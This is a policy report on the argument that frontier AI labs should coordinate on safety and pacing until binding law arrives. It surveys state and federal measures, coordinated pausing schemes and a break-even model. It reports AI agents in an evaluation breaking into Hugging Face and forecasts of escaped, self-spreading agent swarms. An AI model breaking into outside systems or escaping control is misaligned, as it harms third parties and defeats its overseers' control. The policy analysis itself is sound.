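# The stopgap argument for industry coordination on frontier AI before governments can act

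## What private coordination is, and what governments can do so far

Supporters of the stopgap argument think that companies developing advanced AI should agree among themselves now to hold back or slow dangerous systems, because governments cannot yet restrain these systems and an imperfect private arrangement is better than none. They intend the arrangement to last only until governments can take over. Critics think it will last longer, give lawmakers a reason to wait, and set terms that later regulators will struggle to change.

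Much of this dispute depends on what governments cannot yet do. As of December 2026, they can do something about a dangerous AI model, but much less than one would expect from the number of new laws.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called developers or labs, build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. American legislators define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a model counts as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it, including later fine-tuning. The act's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

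A dangerous release, for the purposes of this debate, means putting into outsiders' hands a model that could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that makes this more exact. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

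- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A model can also do harm before release, while only its developer is using it. Both states will require large developers to submit regular summaries of that risk.

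Private coordination means that rival developers agree on safety rules, shared tests, delays or limits without a law that requires it. Restraint by one company alone is not coordination. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology firms (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). No rival had promised to do the same. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, made by one company or by several together, that no regulator can enforce as such.

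### Forms of coordination, from weak to strong

In the mildest form of private coordination, companies tell each other about flaws, attacks and worrying abilities they have found, but each remains free to release whatever it likes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025.

Common standards go a little further, since companies have to agree on how to measure something. In summer 2026 Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a single scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and on a shared playbook for responding to them (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A shared scale does not oblige anyone to withdraw a model that scores badly.

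In joint testing, companies let rivals or a common tester examine their models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August.

An agreed delay is a bigger sacrifice for the labs, because they compete on speed. In the best-known precedent, a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world in 1974 to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the hazards. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules, and the work then resumed.

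In the most far-reaching form of coordination, companies agree to limit development itself, promising not to build certain systems, or not to build them until some condition is met. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This is a strong promise, but it is weakened by letting each company set its own thresholds.

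Most industry coordination so far has been mild. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff and members write guidance on testing and safety practice, run workshops, support outside research through a safety fund and exchange information about threats. The Forum does not license models and cannot order a member to hold one back.

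In July 2023, President Biden's administration obtained the White House commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) from theft and to let outsiders report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI to address large social problems. The commitments did not require any delay or limit what anyone could build, and they applied only to models stronger than those already on the market.

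One line of the 2023 text matters especially here. The companies said they intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. That is the stopgap argument written into a promise, three years before the present debate. (How well the companies kept the promises is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

### What the law requires in December 2026

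Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The laws share the same basic requirements: a large developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

California's law, SB 53, is the only one of the three in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), its main requirements are that developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect stronger protections for whistleblowers. The law also overrides any rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that cities or counties have adopted since the start of 2025. It does not give state officials the power to block a model's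 release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The version legislators passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that ban with disclosure duties, so New York, too, will not be able to stop a release on safety grounds.

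In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus whatever else the office asks for. The requirement is not a licence, because the state does not have to approve the model. Illinois has copied the clause, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

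Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that it is the first state AI law to require independent auditors. The duty to publish a framework begins a year later, as does the duty of every large developer to hire an outside auditor annually. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the act's disclosure and framework duties, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model were very dangerous.

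New York and Illinois have no direct way to stop a release, but both will let the state's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives legal force to a company's written promise not to release a model above some level of risk. New York's legislators presented this as building on private practice. They found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

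The main federal instrument is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Biden's order, which made developers of powerful systems share safety test results with the government. On 21 May he cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the new order because, as O'Brien reported, he disliked the text and feared for America's lead over China. A draft had proposed a 90-day review period, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), but the signed order allows 30 days.

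The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order is in force as an instruction to agencies, but section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so the government cannot use it to stop a release.

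The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives it a legal power to stop a release, but only in the European market, and developers need no approval before they launch.

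In early June 2026, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set up a federal framework and, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, temporarily override certain state AI laws (federal preemption). A discussion draft has no legal force, so it does not bind developers or give anyone the power to stop a release.

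Legal powers are only one part of what this debate calls state capacity. A government also needs expert staff, access to the models and some means of enforcement, and the US government is weak in these areas. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, observes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers but lacks the model access, testing methods and people that frontier evaluation requires. There is no agreed way to measure some of the gravest risks, such as loss of control over a model. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the Treasury got a leading role in the June order partly because few other agencies kept their cybersecurity staff intact through recent cuts.

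Europe has more law but has had trouble getting access to models. When the Commission wanted to examine Mythos in spring 2026, Anthropic told it that the US government would have to agree first, according to people familiar with the talks. The two sides did not reach a deal until 1 June, weeks after the model's launch.

### Improvised control in summer 2026

The US government forced two models off the market ten days after an order that disclaimed any power to clear models. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive, citing national security authorities, to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable, the version for general use, had more safeguards than Mythos, which went to selected users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable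 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The company had looked at a demonstration and said that the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so only the company's side is on record in any detail. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often to firms selling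 chips to China, but it had never before issued an order that shut out every foreign national.

In late June officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June, eighteen days after the directive, Anthropic announced the end of the controls. It also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily.

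Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

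OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a limited preview and, in the same paragraph, objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders against cyberattacks. The broad release followed on 9 July, after a delay of thirteen days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the release, and Quartz (2026) adds that the administration had approved it.

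In practice, Washington can hold up a release for a few weeks. It did so once by stretching an export law and once without a public legal order, and both times it published no standard that a developer could have met in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the two episodes "improvised regulation", which seems fair. Even Anthropic, which faced the harsher of the two, said in its statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in statute. No such process exists. Just Security warns that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with private, one-off directives.

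### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, less than a month after the GPT-5.6 request, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The accident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", made the question urgent.

The attack began during a test, not a product launch, so a power to block releases might not have prevented it. It might also have fallen outside reporting rules. Under the New York and Illinois acts, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage would probably count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and thereby materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The White House accord came in September 2026, two months after the break-in.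 On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

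## The case for coordinating now

By early September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had made the stopgap argument. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as expecting and hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". His reason was that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

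Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can undo some releases, or the harm that follows from them.
2. One developer alone cannot hold back for long while its rivals go ahead.
3. Binding law will arrive after the danger does.
4. Coordination among developers lowers the risk in the meantime.
5. Coordination need not make the later law worse.

If all five hold, developers should coordinate now and hand over to governments once the law is ready. Supporters have to show more than urgency, because someone can agree that the danger is near and the law is slow but still think that private agreements restrain nobody or make the eventual law worse.

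### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Companies can reverse some releases. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because users reach the model over the internet and don't have a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, since anyone may have copied them. Nor can a company undo the theft of a model's weights, or take back a dangerous method that a model has already explained to someone who wanted it.

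AI agents that escape would be even harder to recall. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and he concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

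So the first premise is solid for published or stolen weights, plausible for escaped agents, and weak for an ordinary product launch that the company can reverse the next day.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers will sometimes release a model they should have withheld, and the chance that someone does so grows with the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents who all want the common good, each able to take a step that affects everyone. Each agent relies on its own imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. Because any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, even if the average estimate is sound.

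One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought them in. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five labs each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, all five judge correctly with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one lab releases its model. In general, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each lab's chance of error and N is the number of labs. This chance is 19% with two labs and 65% with ten.

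Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each agent estimates a step's true value with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and goes ahead is about 50%.

The labs in this model are neither greedy nor reckless. Real labs also earn money from a release, so their errors probably lean towards optimism, which raises the risk. But real labs use similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so their errors tend to coincide, which puts the chance that at least one of the five errs somewhere between 10% and 41%. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%, and comparing their assessments would not help them.

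When labs' errors are at least partly independent, comparing their safety judgments helps a lot. If the five labs agreed to release a model of this kind only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrongful release would drop from 41% to under 1%. This is the best theoretical reason for the fourth premise, because coordination would reduce risk even among labs that already mean well.

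A stricter rule would create the opposite problem. If any one of five labs could veto a release, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the safe model would be blocked 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. The mathematics is the same as when one lab wrongly releases a dangerous model, except that here the mistake blocks a safe one. Spoiling can also affect a pause that works only if every lab joins, because a single lab that underrates the danger can wreck it.

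"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any of several agents could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. Agents can do this by sharing data and reasoning or, without communicating, by each requiring a larger expected benefit before acting. In one worked example, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, on a scale where the typical error is 1. In principle, careful labs could therefore remove much of the curse separately, provided each trusted the others to be equally careful.

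The principle also faces a historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly favour it. People who acted against the consensus have often done good. This is a fair reason not to apply the principle to every disputed decision, but it has less force where the error would be permanent and very large.

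### Competition, and the guarantee Anthropic withdrew

The curse would exist without any rivalry, but the labs also compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. Shared test results can correct an honest mistake, but a lab that understands the risk and goes ahead because it expects its rivals to do so needs some assurance about what they will do.

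The clearest example is a promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in 2026. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

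The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 ended that guarantee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason: if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

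Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will hold its own back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is as good. That leaves out the situation in which a careless rival is close behind or in front. There, Anthropic promises no delay. (The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.)

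In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Government action on safety had moved slowly, and it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the thresholds. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

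This evidence has limits. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusion, and it acted on a prediction about competition, since it says in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had also managed some restraint alone. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it says the burden on the company was reasonable. The commitment it gave up was the open-ended promise to stop, which could have made it fall behind the frontier.

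Later events fit this pattern, in which restraint survives only when companies give up little. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors were evidently not alarmed.

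Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He estimated that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85.

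The second premise should therefore say that one developer alone cannot make a *large* sacrifice for long. The evidence supports this version reasonably well, though much of it comes from the companies' own statements about their incentives.

### How late the law will be

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move slowly while AI advances quickly. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The limits of the new state acts partly support his argument, as does the Trump administration's record of largely resisting binding rules. The administration also considers a slowdown dangerous because China would not join in.

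Some lawmakers seem to share the worry. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind the three state acts published a joint statement calling on the labs to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe caused by the labs' own rush (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their appeal matters more than a similar one from a company because they have no obvious interest in seeing private coordination replace their legislation.

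The AI Futures Project disputes the premise that governments cannot act yet. It thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no existing law lets anyone do this, so officials would have to stretch an old statute or wait for Congress to pass a new one. The reader added that Congress is too slow for the timelines under discussion.

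In June, Washington forced two models off the market at short notice, which supports the AI Futures Project on one point. But a sustained slowdown of the whole industry would need a firmer legal basis than a stretched reading of export law. The third premise is right that the government lacks a standing, lawful power to pace development, but it goes too far if it means that the government cannot act in an emergency.

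### Coordinated pausing

The most fully specified scheme for coordination predates the present debate. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers tie pauses to the results of safety tests. It works in five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work on it.
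3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step turns one company's caution into coordination, since the lab that finds the danger does not fall behind by reporting it. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the next, developers agree in advance on when they will pause. In another, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and if any model fails, all the participants pause. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. A stopgap could begin with one of the voluntary versions and become the legal one once a government is ready.

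The scheme depends on tests that a model clearly passes or fails, and Anthropic's experience with such tests is discouraging. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended. If a company cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold, its rivals will be reluctant to stop work because of that company's guess.

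Developers are more willing to coordinate than they once were. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That offer can take effect only if a second developer makes a similar one and someone can verify that both comply. Competition law is another obstacle, and the article treats a coordinated pause as the most serious case.

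### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The employees open by noting that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

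Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories to the letter and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and describes their request as one for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

The letter's signatories asked a government to help build the means to slow down, a more modest request than the call for a slowdown it is often treated as. The letter supports the stopgap argument indirectly, as evidence that many of the people developing frontier AI doubt that the market will set a safe speed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had come to a similar view. Axios reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said the industry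 might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps, and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The Hugging Face break-in changed his mind, as did the pace of progress, which had become drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

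By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outsiders confirming that they have. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, including an antitrust waiver.
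3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step is the stopgap argument itself. The first step makes it workable, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to slow down in exchange for promises it cannot check. The third step limits the others. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and that if they slow down more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

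According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour after publication that "Dario is right". Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

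Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But none of the four had agreed on a limit, a date or a way of measuring speed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is reasonable, though harshly put, because if the companies believe that coordination is urgent and useful, they should be willing to do the lawful parts of it before anyone makes them.

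### The five principles of November

The sequel appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns from what companies might agree among themselves to what a law should contain, and offers five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would have to test the models.
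- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before its developer could use it to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The law would pace the frontier itself. Lifland understands Amodei to favour blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, where Lifland would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research.

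Amodei would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Lifland estimates that if every company observed a 60-to-90-day wait for every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that the uncertainty is wide. He welcomes the measure but thinks the whole plan is too small, because making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and therefore a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek one.

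How much a delay of some months reduces risk depends on what researchers do with the time. Coordination can also lower risk without slowing development, through the joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources that Felstead (2025) lists in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from plainly beneficial collaboration. The fourth premise is therefore likely to be right about the direction of the effect, though nobody has a good estimate of its size.

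### Whether the later law would suffer

Supporters have some evidence that private rules can lead to public ones. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that the same ideas then informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. New York's legislators made much the same point by including the labs' existing practice in their findings. On this view, companies use voluntary arrangements to discover what works, and lawmakers then copy it.

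The companies also say they want the law to take over. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Amodei has also taken positions on terms that could make a later law worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal act to be primarily a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and as insisting that compliance should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes.

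Statements like these are easy to make, and a company can ask for strict law in general while opposing each strict bill. The history of the frameworks is better evidence, but it also allows a less favorable reading. The states mostly copied the duty to publish a framework, which the leading labs were already doing. They did not copy a duty to stop, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its 2023 promise to stop. The fifth premise is only that coordination *need not* harm the law, a weak claim that is hard to deny. Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

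### When the bargain pays

The following rough calculation is this report's own and uses invented numbers to show how these judgments fit together. Suppose that AI poses the same amount of catastrophic risk every month if nobody acts to reduce it, and call one month of that risk one unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | share of the risk that coordination removes | 0.2 |
| L | share of the risk that a good law removes | 0.7 |
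| T | months until the law would otherwise come | 24 |
| D | months by which coordination delays the law | 3 |
| q | chance that coordination leaves the law weaker | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| e | share of the risk that the weaker law fails to remove but the good one would have | 0.3 |
| H | months for which the weakness matters | 60 |

Coordination brings a gain of r in each of the T months before the law would have come, or rT in all. During the D months of added delay the world has coordination, which removes r, when it could have had the law, which removes L. That costs D(L − r). If the law then turns out weaker, the loss is e in each of H months, and since this happens with probability q, the expected cost is qeH. Coordination pays if

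rT > D(L − r) + qeH.

With the example numbers, the gain from coordination is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 units, and the loss from delay is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A 10% chance of a weaker law adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8, which brings the total loss to 3.3, so coordination is worthwhile. At a 30% chance, the expected loss from a weaker law rises to 5.4 and the total to 6.9, so coordination does more harm than good. The gain and the total loss are equal when the chance is about 18%.

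With q at 10%, coordination could delay the law by almost six months and still do more good than harm. A lasting weakness in the law would do much more harm than a short delay, because it would persist for five years, while the stopgap helps for two. Supporters of coordination should therefore worry more about what the law will contain than about whether it arrives a few months late.

The value of r should include only the risk that labs remove by acting together, beyond what each would have removed alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not count, for example, because no rival had to agree to it. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.2, coordination would fail the test even at q = 10%, with a gain of 2.4 against a loss of 3.6.

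The assumption of constant risk leaves out the most, because the case for coordination can depend on when the danger peaks. If models grow more dangerous as they grow more capable, a month in 2029 may carry far more risk than a month in 2027, and the harm from a weak law falls in the later months. If each month after the law's original due date carries twice the risk of a month before it, the harm at q = 10% doubles to 6.6, and coordination no longer does more good than harm. But the next two years may be the more dangerous period, as Amodei's phrase "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" implies. If each month before the due date carries twice the risk of a month after it, the gain doubles to 9.6, and coordination does more good than harm even at q = 30%.

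The formula also treats its terms as independent, but they probably are not. An arrangement that visibly works gives lawmakers a better excuse to wait, so a higher r may raise D. But shared tests and embedded evaluators produce evidence that a legislature lacks, which could bring a good law sooner. D would then be negative, and the delay term would become a gain.

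## The case against: a temporary arrangement that replaces law

Most critics of the stopgap argument agree that frontier AI is dangerous and that the law is too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, then warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. By the break-even condition, rT > D(L − r) + qeH, coordination is worthwhile if it removes more risk before the law arrives than the world loses through a later or weaker law. The critics reject the stopgap argument because they think its supporters have guessed nearly all of these terms too favourably.

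### An excuse to wait

A lawmaker who would rather not vote on AI can cite a signed agreement among the leading companies as a reason not to. If lawmakers do this, coordination raises D, the number of months by which the law comes late.

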